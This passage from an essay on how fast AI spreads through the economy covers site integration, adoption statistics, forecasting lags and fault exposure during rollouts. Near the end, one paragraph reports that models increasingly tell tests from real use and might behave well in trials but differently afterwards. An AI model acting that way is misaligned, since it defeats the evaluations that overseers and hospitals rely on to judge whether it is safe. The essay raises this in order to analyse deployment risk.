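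No model had met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees by November 2026, so the drop-in worker does not exist yet. But scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen steeply, with no sign that progress towards one has stalled.

Even a perfect drop-in worker could run into the factory owners' problem. If the wholesaler's finance manager approves payments only on Fridays, an agent that checks invoices in seconds will save the clerks time but won't get suppliers paid any sooner. To pay them sooner, the company would also have to change the approval rule, which requires a decision but no engineering.

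Sarma and colleagues doubt that evidence will gradually settle this disagreement. Settling it may require seeing how systems far more capable than those of early 2026 fare against real barriers to adoption. AI could transform much of the economy in at least four ways without waiting for most sites.

### Starting with the largest companies

Work and money are concentrated in a small number of organisations. According to the US Census Bureau, roughly 20,000 American companies have 500 or more employees, and they employ a little over half of the private workforce. At the earlier estimate of about 16,000 engagements a year, 6,000 engineers could visit each of those companies once in 15 months.

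One engagement would not transform a large company, though. It may have hundreds of separate processes, and even two editorial units at the broadcaster TV 2 used AI very differently. If each of the 20,000 companies needed 100 engagements, 6,000 engineers would take 125 years to complete all two million. The work would take about ten years if the number of engineers grew by 50 per cent a year, and about five if the work per engagement also halved annually.

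Some of those processes are worth more than others. If a tenth of them held half the value, the growing workforce could reach that half in about five years, even if the work per engagement did not fall. But it is doubtful whether the valuable processes are also the easy ones. Bresnahan and Greenstein found that the computing centres with the most complicated systems were the slowest to leave their mainframes, and a bank's most valuable process may well be the one that relies on forty years of in-house software.

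### Companies built around AI

A new company has no old software to connect and no habits to undo. It can keep all its records in one place, write its rules down from the first day and give its agents suitable permissions. MacroMed, the medical products manufacturer, got results from its new machines only after moving them to a new plant with a new crew. Factory owners in 1900 may have delayed because their old plants still worked, but that reason did not apply to anyone building a new plant.

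New companies start small, however. A company with 1 per cent of a market needs more than 17 years to reach half of it if it grows 30 per cent a year faster than its rivals, and less than six if it doubles its share every year. Doubling is plausible for a software company, but a new hospital needs a building, and a new bank needs a licence and depositors who trust it.

Some of the site work also moves to customers' sites. A new accounting firm run mostly by agents doesn't have to fit them into an existing office, but it still has to get access to each client's records, understand them and learn how the client likes things done. Narayanan lists this kind of integration among the parts of software work that AI is not shortening. New companies are likely to spread fastest where a customer can provide everything the company needs in one file, as with translation or simple tax returns.

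### Tools that people set up themselves

Chat assistants have spread with almost no site work. By February 2026 at least 700 million people used a leading AI system every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). People adopted AI faster than they had adopted the personal computer. Over half the population used AI in some countries, but probably less than a tenth did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

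Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that having access to a tool is different from using it well. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used them on any given day. They also object to a popular chart showing ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, because it compares ChatGPT with services such as Instagram, which is of little use until one's friends join, and Spotify, which was invitation-only at first. Two months is also too short for anyone to have changed how they work.

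They add that ChatGPT apparently took another year to go from 100 million users to 200 million, which made the curve seem to flatten. The later figure of 700 million suggests that the flattening didn't last, although it also counts users of other companies' systems.

Their point about depth holds up better. According to Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, 40 per cent of adults in the United States were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The slides put the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which amounts to saving a quarter of the time people spend using the tools. If use grew to 20 per cent of working hours with the same saving, productivity would be 5 per cent higher. That would be a large effect for a tool that needs no installation, but not a transformation. Bigger gains would need agents that act inside a company's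 systems, and those agents again need permissions and connections.

### Research inside a few laboratories

AI developers do their most advanced research in a few places, and the work is nearly all digital. A laboratory that uses AI to improve AI has one site to set up, and its staff know the models better than anyone.

Sarma and colleagues describe what could follow if AI automates much of AI research. Capabilities would advance quickly inside the laboratories while use in the wider economy lagged, and outsiders would see little until the companies decided to release something. In researcher Tom Davidson's model, which they discuss, even modest automation of research can speed up progress substantially. The better AI systems would then need less fitting at every other site, so automating research could also loosen the limit that site work places on the pace of transformation.

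Critics doubt that laboratory work alone can produce human-level AI. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, asks whether it can be developed in an "ivory tower" or only through use in the world. Narayanan argues in his slides that models have already learned what they can from the internet and now have to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report that they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly, which is wise because such results go out of date quickly. But much useful AI research consists of making models faster or cheaper, where a program can check whether a change worked, and Narayanan accepts that AI could improve greatly at such tasks.

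Discoveries in other fields face delays that computing cannot shorten. Narayanan points out that trials of a new medicine often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. But the trials are part of the drug's development. Once a drug has passed them, any hospital can prescribe it without an engineer's visit, whereas a sepsis model has to be tested again in each new health system. Kapoor and colleagues think the useful question is how to make such tests faster, for example by doing more of them in computer simulations.

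### How fast AI is spreading

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times its level a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Quarterly growth fell from about 144 per cent to about 47 per cent, and the increase in dollars fell from roughly $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. But growth of 47 per cent a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue if it continued for a year.

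The slowdown might mean that Anthropic has sold to the customers who needed little site work and has reached the ones who need a lot. Competitors may also have taken some of the business, or computing power may have been short. Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, which fits a shortage of computing power.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent so far, or 0.6 per cent including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. Much of the spending goes on imports, which limits the gain. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

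These numbers would look much the same whichever camp is right. Data centres are part of the cost of developing and running AI, and their construction adds to GDP before any company has changed how it works. Narayanan and Kapoor expect small productivity gains at this stage because adaptation is slow, while Aschenbrenner would expect them because the drop-in worker does not exist yet. Slow early progress would not show who is right either, since in the earlier example, where the workforce grew and setup work shrank, engineers finished most of the sites in the last year and a half.

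Fitting AI to a company can lower measured productivity for a while. If employees spend 1 per cent of their hours on data connections and trials, the company has that much less to sell, and the statistics seldom count the working system as an asset. Economists call this dip and the later rise a productivity J-curve. A dip is therefore to be expected whether the projects lead to a boom or fail.

A survey that asks companies whether they use AI, as the US Census Bureau's does, counts a company with one enthusiastic user the same as a company that relies on AI agents to operate. Users also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial that Sarma and colleagues cite, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them 20 per cent faster, but they had been 19 per cent slower. Tools have improved a great deal since, but the trial is a good reason to prefer measured hours to users' estimates.

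### Adding a lag to a forecast

The survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues seems to contain an estimate of the lag. Its median dates are 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years. Sarma and colleagues read the second date as including economic deployment.

The wording of the questions doesn't support reading the gap between the two dates as an adoption lag, because both asked respondents what would be feasible, not what people would adopt. Since an occupation is a collection of tasks, the two dates ought to be close together, and the gap mainly shows how much the answers depend on phrasing. It also shrank from 104 years to 69 between surveys a year apart. A forecaster who wants to know the lag has to estimate it directly.

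It is better to estimate separate lags for digital, physical and regulated work, because a single lag for the whole economy would hide most of the important differences between them. The lag for digital work depends on the hours per site, the number of engineers and how fast each is changing. In the earlier examples, a growing workforce took between three and six years to reach 100,000 companies.

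Physical work also needs machines. If annual installations of industrial robots grow by about 7 per cent a year, as the International Federation of Robotics forecasts, going from five million working robots to 50 million will take about 26 years, even if none wear out. If installations doubled every year instead, it would take about six years.

For regulated work, the forecaster adds the time needed to gather evidence and get approval, minus any time that overlaps with other work. California took nine months to approve Waymo's passenger safety plan, but much of that time overlapped with testing. Testing and approving a new drug can take more than a decade.

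The table puts these together with invented dates and lags.

| Kind of work | Share of all work | Year AI becomes able to do it | Lag until AI does half of it | Year AI does half of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 40% | 2030 | 4 years | 2034 |
| Regulated | 20% | 2031 | 9 years | 2040 |
| Physical | 40% | 2035 | 12 years | 2047 |

The weighted average of the last column is about 2040. Someone who used only that average might see no urgency in 2034, when AI would already be doing half of all digital work, which is a fifth of all work in the economy.

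Many jobs fall into more than one row. A surgical robot, for example, needs both installation and approval. The total delay is the longer of the two lags if the hospital can seek approval while engineers install the machine, and the sum of both if one has to wait for the other.

The lags also depend on when AI becomes capable. If that happens early because AI has automated much of AI research, the same systems can probably do more of the work of fitting AI to each site, which shortens the lag for digital work but does little to speed up a drug trial. Companies can also shorten the lag by working in advance, since a connection or test set they build for this year's model will mostly still work for the next one. Forecasts of misuse by a single person should include almost no lag.

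### Faults and the speed of rollout

A slow rollout gives people time to discover a fault while few sites depend on the system. Suppose, as an invented example, that a fault in a shared model causes harm once per 1,000 site-years, where a site-year is one site using the model for a year. If the number of sites N grows at a continuous annual rate g, the sites have accumulated about N/g site-years of use, so the first harm is likely to come when N is around 1,000 × g.

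| Growth in the number of sites | Sites in use when the first harm is likely | Further harms expected during a three-month repair |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | about 700 | 0.2 |
| Grows tenfold every year | about 2,300 | 0.8 |

Faster growth exposes more than three times as many sites to a fault before the first warning and leads to about four times as much harm while engineers work on the repair. Slower growth helps only if somebody reports the fault and the developer responds, as Waymo did after its car drove into floodwater in San Antonio.

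Delaying deployment can also harm people. Waymo's cars have had about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers in the same areas. If that record holds in a new city, each year the city puts off a service that would cover 10 million miles a year can be expected to result in about 30 more injury crashes. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, but they cite resistance to self-driving cars as an example of preserving the status quo for its own sake.

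A rollout that lags far behind the laboratories is only limited reassurance, because people would gather evidence about one model's mistakes while developers moved on to much more capable ones. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

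Competition gives companies a reason to cut the testing that makes a slow rollout useful. If the wholesaler's agent makes a serious mistake once every eight weeks on average, an eight-week trial has a 63 per cent chance of revealing one, and a two-week trial only 22 per cent. But the shorter trial gets the agent into use six weeks earlier and lets the vendor move on to its next customer. Few laws prevent this, because most efforts to manage the risks of general-purpose AI are still voluntary, according to Bengio and colleagues.

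The pressure is weaker where professionals are accountable for their mistakes. In surveys of American doctors that Narayanan and Kapoor cite in their guide, about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this caution to malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation. The figures are two years old, and an office that processes invoices has fewer such safeguards than a hospital.

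Sites that share a model also share its faults, as Waymo's cars do, and a thousand local tests can all miss the same fault. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, according to Bengio and colleagues, so a model might behave well in every hospital's trial and differently afterwards. A repair can reach every site as quickly as the fault did, but the vendor has to notice the problem first.

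Vendors can limit the damage by releasing each new version to a few sites before the rest. If a vendor with 10,000 customers tries a new version on 100 of them for a month, it collects about eight site-years of experience. That is enough to catch a fault that appears every week, but the fault in the example above would have less than a 1 per cent chance of showing up.
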